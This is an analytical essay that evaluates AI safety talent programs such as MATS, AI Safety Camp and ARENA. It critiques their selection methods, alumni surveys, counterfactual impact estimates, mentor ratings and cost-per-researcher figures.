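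MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that the 40 fellows with a referee from academic AI or machine learning had an average mentor rating of 7.18, compared with 7.67 for the 46 without one. The 32 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organization averaged 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the rest. Having an academic referee is a poor indicator of having a doctorate, because undergraduates have academic referees too. MATS compared seven types of referee, so a single half-point gap could plausibly be due to chance.

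Academic referees seem to help applicants get in. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* covers the following cohort, in which mentors ranked 11.3% of applicants with an academic AI referee and 7.1% of those without one. If such referees impressed reviewers equally in the earlier cohort, some fellows who had them may have been admitted with otherwise weaker applications, which could explain their lower ratings. Applicants with a referee from a safety organization had a larger advantage in selection (19.6% against 7.2%), and fellows with such a referee received higher ratings.

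### Early judgments of junior researchers

Reviewers have little information about people who are new to research. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a post by a former PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, reports that first-round reviewers for Berkeley's AI PhD admissions are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. Performance in coding interviews depends partly on whether a candidate has recently solved a similar problem. The post also describes an employer that rejected a candidate because of a clerical error and later hired them for the same job.

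In a small test of first impressions included in the post, an anonymous senior safety researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who were already motivated by AI safety. The researcher rated each person's promise at the time they met and now, on a ten-point scale. The average change was 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The researcher concluded that their first impressions were right on average but noisy.

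Those numbers probably reflect a lot of noise, because most of the ratings fell between 5 and 8. If both sets of ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, their correlation would be about 0.6. With a standard deviation of 1, it would be only about 0.06, and the first impression would be almost no help in predicting the later one. Some of the change must be real, since people improve at different rates. The researcher's first impressions of the two people they now rated highest were "somewhat above average" and "below average."

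The researcher guessed the early ratings from memory, knowing how each person had turned out. Hindsight probably moved these guesses closer to the current ratings, so the true first impressions may have been even less accurate than they appear. For the same reason, the average change of nearly zero is only weak evidence that the researcher was unbiased.

Noise in a program's admissions judgments makes the selection effect smaller. If those judgments have a correlation of 0.2 with later output, admitting the top 5.5% gives a lead of 0.4 standard deviations instead of one. The noise also means that many people just below the cutoff are as good as those just above it, which makes them a useful comparison group.

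### Do doctoral admissions measures predict output?

Most studies of PhD admissions find that grades and test scores do little to predict which enrolled students will do well. At the University of North Carolina, Hall and colleagues found no link between students' publications and their grades, prior research experience, faculty interview ratings or scores on the GRE, a standardized test for graduate applicants. Referees' ratings had some predictive value. On a scale where 1 is best, students who published at least three first-author papers had an average rating of 1.60, compared with 1.93 for those who appeared only as middle authors. Students with no papers averaged 1.82, which wasn't significantly different from the top group's average.

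Brass and colleagues used a much larger sample of 4,659 MD-PhD alumni and tested their models on alumni whose data they hadn't used to build them, a stricter check than MATS's. Grades, test scores, time between college and the program, and demographic data didn't usefully predict how long students took to finish, how much research they did later or where they worked. Comparing only the top and bottom fifths of the group gave the same result.

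Range restriction limits both studies, because neither can show how the rejected applicants would have done. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) uses simulations to show that the correlations researchers observe depend as much on how a program selects students as on what matters in the wider applicant pool. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) uses one university's application records, but it can track graduation, publications and citations only for people who enrolled.

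Weissman cites a rare exception, a 1993 study of a psychology program that didn't use GRE scores in admissions. Scores there correlated at 0.55 to 0.70 with performance in statistics, assessment and research methods courses, much higher than in programs that select on the test. According to *Comment on "Rubric-based holistic review represents a change from traditional graduate admissions approaches in physics"* (2023), that study had 138 students, and a study of 32 students in less quantitative fields found no significant link. These correlations are for coursework, which is closer to what the GRE tests than research is.

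Weissman mainly criticized a study by Miller and colleagues, which concluded that GRE scores don't predict who completes a physics PhD. He objected, among other things, that they compared students within programs of similar rank, which narrows the range of scores and doesn't account for the strengths that got low scorers into top programs. They also entered two overlapping parts of the test separately, which made each look like a weaker predictor. He estimated from their published figures that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile on the two parts combined roughly doubles the odds of finishing for US students. For example, if 60% of low scorers finished, about 75% of high scorers would.

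Where students train may matter more than their prior record. Belavy, Owen and colleagues (2020), in *Do successful PhD outcomes reflect the research environment rather than academic ability?*, followed 198 PhD students in health sciences at an Australian university. Students whose main supervisor worked in one of the university's strategic research centers averaged 3.4 published papers, compared with 1.3 for the rest. Students with a scholarship averaged 4.2, while those without one averaged 1.6. Undergraduate grades and earlier publications were not significantly related to output.

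Selection may also explain part of these differences, since well-regarded supervisors can be choosier about students. The university also awarded scholarships partly on academic merit. Students in the top quarter for merit had published a median of two papers, and those in the bottom quarter none. When the analysis included both merit and scholarships, merit mattered less than having a scholarship. But if merit helps students win scholarships, and the money then lets them publish more, that comparison understates how much merit matters.

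The same problem affects MATS, where applicants with higher scores tended to be ranked by more mentors. If those applicants used that choice to work with the best mentors, a simple comparison can't separate the fellow's ability from the mentor's help.

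## Estimating what a program changed for its participants

Programs and outside evaluators have estimated a program's effect either by asking participants what would have happened without it or by comparing participants' careers before and after.

Participants know things outsiders can't see, such as which job offer they turned down to attend, but they can only guess what would have happened if they hadn't attended. A career history is easier to check, but it shows only that something changed after the program. People often apply for research training because they are already changing direction, so many of their careers would have changed within a year even without the program.

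### What MATS alumni say about their publications and jobs

In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS asked alumni how the program had affected their publications. Of those who answered, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. 10% said it came out more than six months earlier because of the program, and 14% said one to six months earlier. 8% said MATS had made the quality "much higher."

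The 78% is probably a share of the respondents who had published, or about 38 people. MATS describes it as a share of respondents, but it can't be a share of all 72, because only about 49 had published anything. Those roughly 38 people are 53% of respondents and 24% of the roughly 157 alumni MATS was trying to reach.

Combining "possibly" with "probably" hides most of the information in the answers. Suppose "possibly" means a 25% chance that the publication depended on MATS, and "probably" means 75%. The table shows how many of the 49 people would then have published because of the program.

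| How the 38 answers divide | People whose publication depended on MATS | Share of the 49 |
|---|---|---|
| All "probably" | 28.5 | 58% |
| Half and half | 19 | 39% |
| All "possibly" | 9.5 | 19% |

The same headline of 78% is therefore consistent with effects that differ by a factor of three.

The question also asked about a particular publication, so the answers don't show whether the person would have published something else. A doctoral student who spent the summer at MATS writing up a mentor's idea can truthfully say that the paper wouldn't exist without the program, but they might otherwise have written a different paper with their supervisor. The effect on their number of papers could then be zero, even if they answered "probably."

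The answers about when something would have happened and whether it would have happened at all also overlap. The 78%, 14% and 10% add up to 102%, so at least one person seems to have chosen more than one option. In response to a separate question about other achievements, one respondent reported organizing two conferences. They answered that the conferences probably wouldn't have happened otherwise, and also that MATS had sped them up by less than six months and by more than six months. These answers could all be true if they referred to different conferences, but not if they referred to the same one.

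The percentages on jobs are consistent with a group of about 39 people who had got past a first round of interviews. About three (8%) said MATS had not contributed to their progress, 19 (49%) said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 15 (38%) said it had given them credentials that employers could recognize. Saying a program contributed is a much weaker claim than saying the person would not have got the job without it.

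MATS also asked whether the program had made any of these outcomes worse. Many respondents said no, but one said leaving for a while had slightly affected their relationship with their PhD supervisor. Another thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, and a third said the experience had slowed their involvement in AI safety. The percentages MATS reports for publications all describe benefits, so harms like these appear only in the written answers, although a program's average effect should include them.

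### The AI Safety Camp assessment

Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a research consultancy, used both methods to assess AI Safety Camp. They sent a survey to participants from every edition of the camp and got 24 responses. They also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which ran online. These people had had time to publish, and looking up their careers didn't require them to answer a survey.

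| What Arb counted | People | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked participants who published on AI only after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Tracked participants who plausibly changed direction because of it | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same four people, if the camp changed nobody else's path | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Arb reached the first figure by counting people who had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterward. It excluded the camp project and any follow-up work on it, which makes the test stricter than the one behind most programs' publication rates. It then removed those of the 21 who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight.

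Another eight survey respondents said the camp had nudged them toward alignment research, though they were already heading that way. Arb considered 7.9% the most reasonable of the four estimates and concluded, with 70% confidence, that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers but would not have done so without the camp.

That range is too narrow. With eight people out of 101, sampling error alone gives a 70% range of about 5.5% to 11%. Arb's range is about as wide, so it includes almost no extra uncertainty about whether the camp caused the eight people to change direction.

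The assessment has no control group, so it can't show how many of the 21 new authors would have started publishing without the camp. If 15 would have, the camp would account for only the other six. That is plausible because interest in AI safety grew quickly after the three camps, which ran between 2020 and 2022. Arb also warns that the camp attracts people who are already interested in the field and may not have needed it.

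Removing experienced researchers doesn't solve the problem either. A person with no research experience may have decided on a career in AI safety before applying, and an experienced machine learning researcher excluded by Arb's filter may have turned to safety because of the camp. The figure of eight could therefore be too high or too low.

Still, Holton was surprised by how many of the people tracked seemed to owe their position to the camp, having expected nearly all of them to be on the way into AI safety already. Arb's example of a typical researcher among the eight is Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

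The assessment also contains a small arithmetic error. It reports that 48 of the 101 tracked people (48.5%) had some publication in AI or AI safety, but 48 of 101 is 47.5%, and 48.5% would be 49 people. The error doesn't affect the estimates of the camp's effect, since this count appears to include people who had published before they attended.

### What a new researcher costs

Arb divided the camp's proposed budget, $60,000 to $300,000 a year, by the number of new researchers it expected from 100 participants.

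| Yearly budget | If 10% become researchers | If 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 each | $12,000 each |
| $300,000 | $30,000 each | $60,000 each |

The assessment's summary gives the cost as roughly $12,000 to $30,000, a range that covers only the two middle estimates. At the survey's lowest rate, 1.6%, the cost would be about $37,000 on the smaller budget and $187,000 on the larger.

All these figures depend on the assumption that a camp of 100 would work as well as the three Arb tracked, which averaged about 34 participants each. The rate could fall if a larger camp admitted people with less interest in research or gave each participant less of the organizers' time.

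Arb compared the cost with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals in AI safety. Grants that paid people to build their skills averaged $53,000 a year. Arb argued that the camp would compare favorably even if every such grant produced a new researcher. But the camp works with people at an earlier stage, and someone it draws into the field may later need one of those grants. The camp's budget also excludes the value of participants' time, which was mostly unpaid.

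Later in the assessment, Arb compares the cost of creating a new researcher, about $40,000, with the cost of paying an existing one for a year, about $80,000. The $40,000 is above the summary's range, and Arb doesn't explain the change. The comparison would favor the camp more strongly at $12,000 per new researcher, but at $187,000 it would favor paying the existing researcher.

The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment. Holton and Yagudin later added a note that Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. The directors and the organizers could comment before publication, although the note describes Holton's investigation as independent.

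Leech is also one of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, and Arb presents him as typical of the researchers the camp produces. The assessment gives the number of respondents who called it pivotal as four in one place and five in another. If it was four, leaving Leech out would lower the share from 17% (four of 24) to 13% (three of 23). His answer may still be true, but the result of such a small survey shouldn't depend on a director of the company that ran it. To its credit, Arb published the unflattering 1.6% alongside the higher figures.

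### The 2026 audit of 17 programs

Few other programs have allowed this much scrutiny. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programs, including MATS, LASR Labs, SPAR and the Anthropic Fellows. Thomas-Walters used AI to search for published results, then checked each figure against the program's website.

ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, was not among the 17. After the audit appeared, it published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The last column below is based on ML4Good's own description of that assessment.

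| What the program has published | Audited programs, out of 17 | ML4Good |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 | No, but it aims to for its next cohort |
| The response rate for its outcome survey | 2 | Yes |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 | Yes |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 | No, but it chose them before surveying alumni |
| Caveats beside its headline figure | 2 | Yes |

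Every audited program that mentions what would have happened without it relies on participants' own estimates. BlueDot Impact, which offers AI safety courses, says 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months." According to Thomas-Walters, BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or give the number of graduates.

ML4Good's assessment improves on this by including estimated outcomes for alumni who didn't respond, which most programs leave out. ML4Good also chose its outcome measures before the survey, so staff couldn't pick whichever ones looked best afterward, though they may already have known how some alumni were doing. But without a comparison group, neither the outcomes nor the cost per outcome can show how much ML4Good caused.

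Thomas-Walters observed that the best-funded programs tended to share the fewest details, while AI Safety Camp, one of the poorest, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, argued in reply that AI Safety Camp had struggled to raise money and needed to persuade donors, while programs that were already funded had less reason to pay for an assessment.

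Kidd also said that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. The audit therefore covers only what outsiders can check. Funders may know more, but alumni, applicants and other donors can't use those findings.

In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Chris Clay reported that several fellowship leaders wanted to know the share of people who would have entered AI safety without a fellowship, which Clay called the "Golden Egg".

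### How a comparison group changes the picture

Future Academy, a related program outside the audit, did survey people it rejected. It was a six-month program on high-impact careers, rooted in effective altruism and aimed mainly at students. It received about 400 applications and started with 25 fellows, of whom 21 finished. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* compares the fellows with the top 30 rejected applicants who weren't already heavily involved in effective altruism. The staff offered these applicants a $20 gift card to answer a survey, and 14 did.

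Among the fellows, 92% said they had changed their career in a way they thought would do more good, compared with 71% of the rejected applicants. This 21-point gap is a better estimate of the program's effect than the 92% alone, but part of it may be due to selection, since the fellows had stronger applications.

The 71% represents ten people, so one different answer would move it by seven points. Rejected applicants who had made progress may also have been more willing to reply. The comparison can't establish how large Future Academy's effect was, but it shows that people who apply for this kind of program often change direction without it.

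Impact Academy's main measure relied more heavily on judgment. Staff scored how much good they expected each fellow's career to do, subtracted the score from before the program, and multiplied the rise by their estimate of the program's share of the credit. In their example, a fellow rises from 2 to 10 and the program gets 10% of the credit:

(10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8

If the staff had guessed 50% instead, the score would have been 4, a fivefold difference due to a number that nobody observed. The rejected applicants ended with expected career scores 40% lower than the fellows', but the people who ran the program did the scoring and had not surveyed the rejected group at the start.

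### Would someone else have filled the job?

Even a perfect estimate of the effect on participants would not show how much the field gained. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got the job without the program and the job would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good. None of the audited programs had published evidence on whether employers could have hired someone equally good.

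Suppose 100 alumni of a program take jobs in AI safety, and 40 of them would not have done so without the program. If employers would otherwise have filled 30 of those 40 jobs with equally good people, the program has added ten people's work at those employers, although it can report 100 placements.

The effect on the whole field also depends on what happens to the 30 people who lost out. If they take other safety jobs that would have stayed empty, the field still gains. If they leave for other work, the program has mostly changed who does the research. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the field is short of capable people or jobs.

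The available evidence suggests that how easily employers could replace a program's alumni depends on seniority. In a review of the field's staffing needs that Thomas-Walters cites, Weronika Żurek identifies shortages of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programs in 2026. With that many people seeking junior research posts, an employer who loses one good candidate can probably find another. A program that produced a few experienced research leads might therefore add more to the field than one with a much higher placement rate.

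Replacement may matter less where employers hire everyone who meets their standard, or create a post because they have found the right person. Alumni who start organizations can also add jobs that wouldn't otherwise exist. Independent researchers don't take anyone's post, but they compete for grants. Arb argues that if money is the main constraint, AI Safety Camp won't advance the field by producing more researchers unless they attract funding from elsewhere, such as universities, governments or companies.

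Alumni who answered MATS's 2025 survey most often said they had gained better skills and stronger resumes, and they named a reference from their mentor 21 times. Better skills can increase the amount of good research that gets done. A stronger resume or a reference helps the alumnus, but perhaps partly by moving them ahead of another candidate who would have done the job just as well.

The closest Thomas-Walters found to evidence from employers came from 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit that also recommends candidates to employers. It reported 15 cases in which organizations hired people they "weren't otherwise exploring." This suggests that the employers would otherwise have hired someone else, but not that the other person would have been worse. Thomas-Walters suggests finding this out by asking hiring managers, when they make a hire, who else reached the final stage and what they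 would have done if the chosen candidate had not applied.

### Getting people into the field sooner

Kidd's main reply to the audit was that MATS tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not only to place people who would never have found such a job. This is why it chooses the strongest applicants. Kidd presumes these people would have taken a better option, such as an immediate job offer, if they had one.

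Choosing MATS suggests that a fellow preferred it to the alternatives available that month, but it doesn't show how long the fellow would otherwise have waited for a job. The strongest applicants may be the ones who would have waited the least.

If a program aims to get people into the field sooner, its measured effect depends on when it is evaluated. Suppose ten people would each have found a safety job two years after applying to a program, but the program places them all after six months. One year after applying, all ten are working in the field, and none would have been without the program. After three years, all ten would be working in it either way, so the effect on the placement rate has fallen from 100 percentage points to zero. The program has still added 15 person-years of work, provided the jobs would otherwise have stayed empty.

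An evaluator who checks only at one year would wrongly conclude that the program had created ten careers, and one who checks only at three years would conclude that it had no effect. Comparing how long each group took to find a first job would avoid both mistakes.

MATS's published figures provide little evidence of how much sooner participants started a career because of the program. The 10% and 14% in its 2024 survey measure how much sooner people published. MATS's follow-up to the 2024 extension counts fellows in full-time safety work after about five months, but doesn't measure how quickly similar people found such work without the program.

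Founders' accounts are more specific. According to the entry for Apollo Research in the 2024 survey, the organization would not exist without MATS. The entry for Timaeus lists the program's influence as ["Very hard to say."] Kidd quotes Timaeus's director, Jesse Hoogland, as saying that something like its research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. By that estimate, MATS probably brought the research forward by more than a year, so it deserves credit for some of Timaeus's work but not all of it.

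How much a year is worth depends on when the work has to be done. Kidd expects AI to match human abilities across the board within a few years. If so, research done a year from now could be worth much more than the same research done five years from now. Someone who expects slower progress should care more about how good a researcher the participant eventually becomes. These expectations also affect the choice between a short program and a doctorate, which takes a median of 5.7 years, although many students do useful safety research before they finish.

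### Screening candidates for employers

Programs may also help employers by finding promising people, even if those people would have entered the field anyway. An employer who trusts a program's admissions process can spend less time searching. When a reader raised this point, Thomas-Walters agreed that screening is a real service and suggested measuring it by asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

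No program appears to have published such an estimate. To use invented figures, if hiring from MATS saved an employer 100 hours of senior staff time at $200 an hour, the saving would be $20,000. That is a third of the roughly $60,000 that one technical fellow can receive in stipend and computing over 12 weeks. On this rough calculation, screening would be a substantial benefit but would not pay for the program by itself.

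A program could provide some of that benefit at much lower cost than a fellowship by testing applicants and, with their permission, sharing the results with employers. But an admission test can't replace a reference from a mentor who has watched someone work for three months, though the value of that reference depends on how well mentors can judge research ability.

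## Judging skill through ratings, tests and hiring

A published paper or a safety job is indirect evidence of skill, because both also depend on co-authors, contacts and how many jobs are open. More direct evidence comes from mentors who have watched a fellow work, from fellows' own ratings of what they learned, and from employers.

### How MATS mentors rate fellows

MATS mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment (roughly, commitment to reducing AI risks). MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* averages the four scores on a ten-point scale.

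| Cohort | Fellows | Average | Range for the middle half | Share scoring 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (summer 2024) | 95 | 7.20 | 6.38–8.12 | 22% |
| 7.0 (winter 2025) | 76 | 7.34 | 6.50–8.00 | 33% |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 106 | 7.16 | 6.56–7.75 | 25% |
| 9.0 (winter 2026) | 93 | 7.52 | 6.75–8.25 | 40% |

MATS concludes that the ratings were stable and that 25–35% of fellows scored 8 or higher, but its table shows shares from 22% to 40%. Cohort 9.0 scored 0.36 points higher than cohort 8.0, a larger difference than chance would usually produce in groups of this size.

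That lead doesn't show that the later fellows were better, because MATS didn't measure every cohort the same way. For cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, it calculated its own combined score. In its analysis of the coding test, MATS puts the averages for that score at 6.98 to 7.10, about 0.2 points below the table's figures, so a different formula can move an average by more than half the gap between cohorts.

Mentors may also avoid the ends of the scale. One MATS mentor, discussing a related question about whether a fellow's research should continue, described giving 7s and 8s to people they were excited about and feeling bad about giving a 9 or 10 without an obvious reason. According to MATS, mentors strongly endorsed 94% of the 60 fellows in summer 2023 to continue their research, so the endorsement does little to distinguish stronger fellows from weaker ones.

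MATS publishes only one rating per fellow, so the ratings can't show improvement. A fellow who arrives at a level of 4 and leaves at 7 would get a lower rating than one who arrives and leaves at 8, even though only the first improved. PhD supervisors also don't fill in the same form, so an employer can't use an average rating of 7.5 to judge whether a typical fellow is better or worse than a third-year doctoral student.

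### One impression or four skills

The four scores mostly rise and fall together. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between people. The best combination would capture about 25% of the variation if the four scores were unrelated and 100% if they always moved together. It captured 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between a typical pair of scores.

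MATS attributes this to the *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression of someone affects judgments that are supposed to be separate. A mentor who likes a fellow's experiments may also rate the fellow's safety knowledge highly without having seen much of it.

The same pattern could arise without a halo effect if good researchers tend to be good at all four things. MATS's analysis can't distinguish the two explanations, since that would require independent raters for each quality. But a halo effect is more likely given selection, which should have weakened the correlations between the four qualities, as it did with the decathletes, yet they are still fairly strong.

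The halo is incomplete, since a second component accounts for another 21–23% of the variation. Mentors seem to distinguish at least two things, though MATS doesn't identify the second. The MATS written summary gives this component only 10–15%, which doesn't match the table.

A high score for research execution is therefore weak evidence of skill at execution specifically. If fellows with doctorates ran better experiments but knew less about AI safety, the halo effect could make both differences look smaller in the scores.

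### Grades for research plans

MATS fellows also write a research plan during the program, which reviewers grade. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that these grades barely correlate with the mentors' ratings of the same fellows.

| Cohort | Fellows with both scores | Correlation with mentor rating | Correlation with having published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 72 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
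| 8.0 | 98 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| 9.0 | 86 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The highest correlation, 0.23, means that the grades account for only about 5% of the variation in ratings, and with 72 fellows it is barely distinguishable from zero. The correlations with publication are effectively zero, but the cohort 9.0 result is weak evidence because so few of its fellows had had time to publish.

MATS suggests that the newest grading scheme may measure something mentors don't look for, such as how much a project would reduce the risk from AI. An excellent plan can also be followed by poor work. For team projects, MATS averaged the grades across the team's entries, which would hide differences between team members.

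MATS recommends relying on mentors' ratings as the cleaner measure of a fellow's performance. The weak correlations between the measures don't support that choice, because they don't show which measure is less accurate. Mentors have seen far more of the fellow's work, which is a better reason to trust their ratings, but they have also spent months on the project and may want it to look successful.

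### Before and after ARENA

ARENA comes closest to measuring improvement. It has surveyed participants about their skills in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) and evaluations (testing what a model can and will do).

| Course | Participants | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
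| 4.0 (autumn 2024) | 33 | 5.64 out of 7, end only | 5.44 out of 7, end only | 6.0 out of 7, end only |
| 5.0 (spring 2025) | 28 | 3.4 to 6.1 out of 10 | 3.2 to 6.4 out of 10 | 3.9 to 7.5 out of 10 |
| 6.0 (autumn 2025) | 27 | 3.7 to 6.1 out of 10 | 3.2 to 5.8 out of 10 | 4.2 to 7.0 out of 10 |

All of these are self-assessments. ARENA gives applicants a coding test, but its reports don't mention giving participants another at the end.

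For the 4.0 course, ARENA asked about confidence in specific tasks only on the last day, so those figures have the same problem as MATS's ratings. For the next two courses it asked on both occasions, and the whole cohort appears to have answered, which is an advantage over the alumni surveys.

In its report on the 6.0 course, ARENA gives two sets of starting scores. The summary has 3.7 for interpretability and 4.2 for evaluations, while a later passage has 3.4 and 3.9. The later pair matches the 5.0 course, as does much of the surrounding text, so ARENA probably carried these numbers over by mistake. Using them would raise each gain by 0.3 points.

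A rise in confidence can understate or overstate a rise in skill. Some participants in 6.0 said the course had shown them how much they hadn't known, so their first ratings had been too high. Suppose someone starts at 5 but would have said 3 with a better idea of the subject. If they finish at 6, they have gained three points on a consistent scale but only one in the survey. Participants may also overstate what they learned because they have just enjoyed an intensive month together.

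ARENA reports that 5.0 participants' confidence in designing evaluations rose from 4.2 to 9.0 after a week on the subject. On ARENA's skill questions, 10 means a complete expert. A week is unlikely to have brought the average participant close to that level. More likely, participants felt sure they could repeat the kind of task they had just practiced.

Participants also estimated how long they would have needed to learn the material alone: 10.2 weeks in 4.0, 9.3 in 5.0 and 10.8 in 6.0. The taught part takes four weeks, so by these estimates the course saved them five to seven weeks. The estimates are guesses, but they are more useful to a prospective applicant than the skill scores because they compare the course with a realistic alternative. In summer 2023, MATS fellows similarly rated their improvement in technical skill, compared with the summer they would otherwise have had, at 7.2 out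 of 10.

ARENA could also compare the two training routes directly, at least for these skills. Eleven of the 28 participants in ARENA 5.0 and seven of the 27 in 6.0 held or were pursuing a technical doctorate, but ARENA hasn't published their scores separately. These participants might start higher and gain less, which would indicate that a PhD already teaches some of this material, though with so few people only a large difference would be visible.

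### What alumni credit

When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the program had helped them, they could choose more than one answer.

| What helped | Times named |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger resume | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

MATS's written summary puts connections and a stronger resume ahead of skills, which is partly true only if the answers are grouped. Resume, connections and references together account for 75 of the 126 mentions (60%), compared with 32 (25%) for skills. One person could have chosen all three, so those 75 mentions may come from far fewer people.

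The table covers up to 106 respondents. If all of them answered this question, 30% credited MATS with improving their skills. MATS doesn't report how many skipped the question, so the share among those who answered could be much higher.

Even at ARENA, which exists to teach, participants in the 4.0 course most often named meeting talented and like-minded people as their most valuable gain. Confidence to take on machine learning work came third. Participants may still have learned a great deal but valued the people more, particularly if the course materials are free to use at home.

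### The dispute over depth

A short program may teach people to finish projects without teaching them to choose important ones. In the comments on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a MATS mentor wrote that a large majority of the projects at a recent cohort's poster session pursued "shallow" investigations. The mentor had only skimmed the posters and acknowledged that deep scientific work is hard to complete in three months, but saw few projects even heading toward it.

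The mentor blamed incentives, arguing that even if mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking carefully, a fellow's career benefits most from a project that other people can easily see and judge. MATS's own figures support this point. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, over 60% of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment. For summer 2026, MATS advertised one large group of mentors partly by saying that the group's projects usually lead to a first-author or joint first-author paper.

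Another critic, who hires for Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, argued that the median fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half the fellows finished the program unable to explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Someone who had attended both the 4.0 and 8.0 programs guessed that quality had fallen slightly. They remembered more impressive people in 4.0, but also more very incompetent ones, and thought that most fellows in 8.0 were very concerned about the threat.

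Kidd replied that a growing number of mentors care mainly about research execution, usually in machine learning, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. Kidd considers this a strength and added that many respected mentors think people can learn strategy and research taste (a sense of which questions are worth pursuing) on the job.

Kidd also said that measures of fellows' technical ability, including mentor ratings, had "consistently increased." The average ratings MATS later published don't show this. For the three latest cohorts at the time of the discussion, in late 2025, the averages were 7.20, 7.34 and then 7.16. Kidd may have been thinking of earlier cohorts too, but the published averages start with cohort 6.0.

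Fellows may have become better at running experiments but less knowledgeable about the reasons for them. The combined rating would not show this, because a rise in one score would cancel out a fall in the other. MATS could check by publishing the average for each of the four scores, though the halo effect would make even those averages hard to interpret.

### What a doctorate might add

The usual argument for a doctorate is that it gives people time to learn how to choose a problem, recover when an approach fails and work without close supervision. Kidd partly agreed in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, saying that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average and that many people should stay in academia and get a PhD.

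Kidd gave no figures for this. It fits the finding that an applicant's publication record helps predict later publications, but experienced fellows may have been stronger before they got the experience. Nobody appears to have measured how much research skill AI safety doctoral students gain, either by grading their work at the start and end of the degree or by having the same people rate both them and a group of fellows.

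The mentor who found the posters shallow described their own three-month internship in 2017 as an example of a better approach, and was not arguing for longer training. They spent most of the internship sitting and thinking about AI safety. It produced some blog posts and nothing that was easy to judge, but they believe it nudged them toward thinking more deeply afterwards. For a recent cohort, they chose fellows who seemed happy to spend the whole program that way, and didn't yet know how it would turn out.

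If pressure for visible results is the problem, a doctorate helps only when it relieves that pressure. A student with five years of secure funding and a patient supervisor can risk spending a year on work that fails, but one whose supervisor expects a conference paper every few months may have less freedom than a fellow with a sympathetic mentor. MATS also supports slower work through a theory track, whose goal it describes as "durable conceptual progress" rather than experimental results on today's models.

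### What employers look for

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each one can mentor only a few juniors well, so organizations with money to hire still turn away promising people who would need close supervision.

In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd said some people at OpenAI were managing 10 to 20 others, and one person on Anthropic's alignment science team was managing 18. When managers are this stretched, an employer considers whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management and could soon manage others, so even a skilled junior researcher can fall short.

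Competition would raise the standard for selection even if nobody's skills changed. Kidd estimated that the field grows by about 25% a year and applications to MATS by about 50%. If both rates continued for three years, the field would roughly double while applications more than tripled.

Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programs in 2026 looks plausible. MATS planned three programs with roughly 100 fellows in each, and Kidd put one recent SPAR round at about 300 people. Two SPAR rounds of that size and the three MATS programs would supply around 900. But fewer people will compete for junior posts than the estimate suggests, because it counts people twice if they complete two programs in a year, and many part-time fellows are students who won't be looking for a job yet.

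Employers told Teichman that they learn most about a candidate from having worked with them, or from a strong recommendation by a colleague they trust. They considered both much better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant."

This weakens the value of a PhD as a credential, but not necessarily the value of doing one. A student whose supervisor is well known in AI safety can get a reference that employers trust, based on years of joint work instead of months. A student in an unrelated group may finish with more papers but no referee known to safety organizations. Several employers also said that three-month projects are often too short to show whether a researcher works well without close supervision. A doctorate has an advantage there, though most MATS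 fellows now stay much longer than three months.

MATS is a fellowship program, so it has an interest in reporting that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. Teichman describes the results as impressions from interviews and doesn't report how many of the 23 interviewees held each view.

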